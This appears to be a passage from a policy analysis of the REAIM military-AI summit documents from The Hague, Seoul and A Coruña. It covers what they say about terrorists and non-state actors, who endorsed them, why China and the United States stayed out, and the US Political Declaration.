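| Document | Passages on non-state actors, terrorists or proliferation | Endorsing states | United States | China |
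|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action (The Hague, February 2023) | None | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Blueprint for Action (Seoul, September 2024) | AI's part in the spread of weapons of mass destruction; "irresponsible actors" acquiring military AI | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Pathways to Action (A Coruña, February 2026) | Tampering with data by non-state actors | 35 at the close, 45 on a later list | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

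### What the texts contain

The Call to Action, which REAIM (2023) published in The Hague, contains nothing on non-state actors, terrorists or proliferation, and the word "weapon" does not appear in its 25 paragraphs. Human rights experts and academics criticised the omission of AI-guided drones, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. The endorsers acknowledged that AI develops "primarily in the civil domain" and concluded that companies and researchers should join the discussion. They did not draw the further conclusion that armed groups can buy much of the same technology.

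Two paragraphs of the Blueprint for Action come closer to addressing non-state acquisition of autonomous weapons. In paragraph 5 of REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), the endorsers want to stop AI from contributing to the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction "by state and non-state actors including terrorist groups". A group might, for example, use AI to help it make a nerve agent or a pathogen. This is the only paragraph in the Blueprint that mentions terrorists, but it does not cover a drone that picks its own targets and carries an ordinary explosive, because such a drone is not a weapon of mass destruction.

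Paragraph 6 of the Blueprint calls for "robust control and security measures" to prevent "irresponsible actors" from acquiring or misusing dangerous military "AI capabilities". These capabilities presumably include autonomous weapons, since paragraph 4 lists AI-enabled weapons among the uses that deserve particular attention. The Blueprint does not define "irresponsible actors", a term that surely covers terrorists but might also cover a government that the reader distrusts.

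The Blueprint goes further than the CCW's principle (f) in calling for measures against acquisition, since under principle (f) governments need only consider the risk that terrorists will acquire a weapon. The word "capabilities" also covers software. But the Blueprint specifies no measures, and it adds that they should not undermine "equitable access" to AI outside the military domain. That condition protects much of what an armed group would need. For example, if a group refits a commercial quadcopter with free image-recognition software, everything it has acquired is civilian until it adds the explosive.

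Neither passage appears in the 2026 document, REAIM's Pathways to Action, which mentions non-state actors only once. In paragraph 17, endorsers are to protect their data against "compromise, poisoning or other manipulation, also by non-state actors, including terrorist groups". Poisoning means corrupting the data a system learns from so that the system later makes mistakes. The paragraph is about terrorists sabotaging a government's AI, not acquiring weapons. Keeping data confidential might incidentally make targeting software harder to steal, at least if "data" includes the trained model.

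Pathways also recommends risk assessments before a military deploys an AI system, but these cover "legal, humanitarian and operational risks". An assessor could follow the recommendation without considering whether an insurgent group might acquire the system, a risk that principle (f) had raised with governments seven years earlier. Pathways says it builds on the Blueprint, so it does not renounce paragraph 6. But it was meant to turn the earlier principles into practical steps, and it includes none for this principle.

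The paragraphs on industry are a missed opportunity. Companies take part in REAIM, and armed groups that build their own weapons rely on companies' products. A voluntary document could have asked drone makers to check unusual bulk orders, or software firms to watch for customers who are fitting out weapons. Pathways instead asks industry to work on user interfaces and support research on making AI secure and reliable, which are reasonable requests but concern weapons that armies buy.

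After the first summit, the Dutch government set up a commission of experts, which reported in 2025. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, lists the report's five core recommendations, none of which concerns non-state acquisition.

### Who endorsed them

Counts of endorsers vary because governments can join after a summit ends. Wopke Hoekstra, then the Dutch foreign minister, announced more than 60 endorsers of the Call to Action in his *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (2023). A month later, Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia.

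Lee's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military* reports that 96 countries sent government representatives to Seoul. About 60 endorsed the Blueprint. The organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*.

Support then fell sharply. On 5 February 2026, the last day in A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed Pathways, according to Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Her Reuters report leaves China out of the 2023 endorsers, although Reuters reported at the time that China signed. RSIS counted 40 endorsements by 26 February. The list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45 names and is undated but presumably later.

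Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal are on the Spanish list, but Nigeria, Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger are not. The four absent states had no particular reason to endorse Pathways quickly, since it would do little about the jihadists' drones. Türkiye told the CCW expert group that it did not want a binding treaty, but it is on the list, so it evidently finds voluntary commitments easier to accept.

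### China's refusal in 2024

Beijing has not publicly explained why it declined the Blueprint. The day after the summit closed, a Dragon TV journalist asked about it at a Foreign Ministry press conference. Spokesperson Mao Ning said that China had sent a delegation and set out its principles on AI, which other parties "well recognized", and that it would remain "open and constructive" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024). She did not mention the Blueprint.

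Ma Shengkun, the head of the Chinese delegation, told the summit that major powers should respect other countries' security concerns and avoid an arms race, according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). The newspaper, which belongs to the Communist Party, complained that foreign media had hyped China's absence from the list of endorsers, but it did not explain why China was absent.

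The rest is inference. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* identifies the passage on nuclear weapons as the main obstacle. Paragraph 5 of the Blueprint calls for "human control and involvement" in every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision on their use. The Call to Action, which China had endorsed, contained no similar provision. The United States, Britain and France had made almost the same pledge in a 2022 paper for the parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it, so China may not have wanted to be seen giving way.

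In November 2024, however, two months after the Seoul summit, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two positions are compatible. China might well accept the Lima statement, which covers only the decision itself, but refuse the Blueprint's passage, which also covers whatever informs the decision. That could include the software that analyses warnings of an incoming attack.

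A government's vote on one nuclear text is a poor guide to its view of another. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained. China was not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained. Britain voted against the resolution even though it had co-hosted the summit that produced the Blueprint.

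Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, gave Fox News (2024) a broader explanation. He thinks that China is wary of any agreement it did not help design, and that it sees such agreements as attempts to limit its military edge. This is hard to reconcile with China's endorsement of the Call to Action, which the Dutch hosts drafted, unless China signed because the Call committed it to so little.

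### Could the language on terrorists have been the problem?

The Seoul text's mention of terrorists was almost certainly not why China declined to endorse it. Eleven months before Seoul, in October 2023, China had presented its own principles in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which calls on countries to work together against the "misuse and malicious use" of AI by terrorists, extremists and cross-border criminal gangs. China also had the United Nations circulate the Initiative as an official document.

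The Initiative is vague. It concerns misuse, so it does not directly address how terrorists acquire the technology, and China proposed no particular measure. In the same document, China also wants AI technologies available to the public "under open-source terms". That would help poorer countries, which is the stated aim, but the groups China wants to stop could download the software too.

The Blueprint's paragraph on "irresponsible actors" is a more plausible source of trouble. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, partly to slow its military's use of AI. In the Initiative, China opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. A Chinese diplomat could have read "control and security measures" against "irresponsible actors" as a justification for the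 chip restrictions, particularly as the promise of equitable access covered only non-military uses. No Chinese official seems to have made this objection in public. If it did play a part, the dispute was over whether the phrase could be used against China, and more precise wording about terrorists and armed groups might have avoided it.

### Both powers stay out in 2026

China also declined to endorse Pathways, which has no passage on nuclear weapons, so the nuclear explanation may be right for 2024 but cannot account for both refusals. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates a Chinese foreign ministry account of the summit, in which the head of delegation, Li Chijiang, called for weapons to remain under human control and for the UN to play "its due role", but gave no reason for staying out.

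Geopolitechs also summarises an article by Jin Liang, a reporter for the official newspaper *Beijing Daily*, who argues that China found the principle of "responsible use" too vague and feared that the rules would lock in Western countries' lead. This is a journalist's interpretation, though a state newspaper would be unlikely to print one that embarrassed the government.

China's preference for the UN probably matters more than either account suggests. In November 2025 it voted for the Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI. In June 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, presented its proposals at the informal UN meeting created by that resolution, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). China was therefore willing to discuss military AI with the Netherlands and South Korea. It had also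 recommended the UN in 2023, but it still endorsed that year's summit document.

The American refusal is almost the reverse. By 2026 the Trump administration had turned against UN work on military AI, but it had said that it welcomed talks elsewhere, and REAIM is the most obvious place for them. Washington does not appear to have published a reason for declining Pathways. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered on 27 October, comes closest to giving one. It calls efforts to control AI through "the UN or other global bodies" counterproductive. That objection hardly fits a summit whose document is voluntary, but the administration might not make the distinction.

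Two passages in Pathways may have given American officials more specific grounds, though this is an inference from the text. The first asks endorsers to uphold international human rights law where it applies. The United States had told the First Committee in November 2025 that it did not accept that law as relevant to military AI, although the Blueprint, which the Biden administration endorsed, had also mentioned it. The second takes note of the UN resolution that the United States had just voted against.

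Analysts mostly point to the change of government. Just Security cites the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which would replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" and accept no limit on military AI beyond "any lawful use". Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, report that the United States and China sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul. Horowitz, who worked on these policies in Biden's Pentagon, regrets the change. Jin's explanation is that Washington wants to keep its technological lead and avoid "binding international rules". That may describe American thinking in general, but Pathways was not binding.

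The single mention of terrorists cannot have been the obstacle for the United States. It concerns protecting military data from tampering, which any defence ministry wants, and the October statement included a complaint about attacks by "criminal actors" on American infrastructure. The United States had also endorsed the Blueprint's stronger language in 2024 and voted for the General Assembly's clause on non-state actors in 2025.

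The two powers' absence does not explain why so many other countries stayed out. Delegates told Waldersee that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitate to sign anything. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. If Afina is right, Pathways might have won even fewer endorsements with a practical rule on keeping weapons from armed groups, although governments would want others to follow such a rule.

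### The American Political Declaration

The United States launched its own voluntary text at the Hague summit on 16 February 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, reproduce the November 2023 version and comment on each of its ten measures. Steene helped to develop the declaration at the Pentagon. The measures include legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, training, and testing throughout a system's life. Endorsing governments also promise to publish appropriate information about how they carry out the measures, which none of the REAIM documents requires.

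The Declaration does not mention non-state actors, terrorists or transfers. Two of its measures have some indirect value against theft. States should test the security of their military AI, and should be able to deactivate a system that shows "unintended behavior". But the second measure is about malfunctions, and a stolen weapon may be working properly when it attacks the thief's chosen targets. The Pentagon's directive had already required designers to guard against "unauthorized parties", so the Americans could have proposed that clause to other countries.

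Amber Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the number of endorsing states rose from 32 on 1 November 2023 to 45 less than two weeks later. By late October 2024 it was close to 60, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The original February version contained the pledge on human control of nuclear weapons. The United States had removed it by November, but here too, dropping the nuclear language did not persuade China to join.

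The endorsing states held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, but the process stopped after the change of administration in 2025, according to Just Security. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that REAIM could take over some of its work on helping armed forces use AI responsibly. According to RSIS, there was no indication as of late February 2026 of whether a fourth summit would take place.
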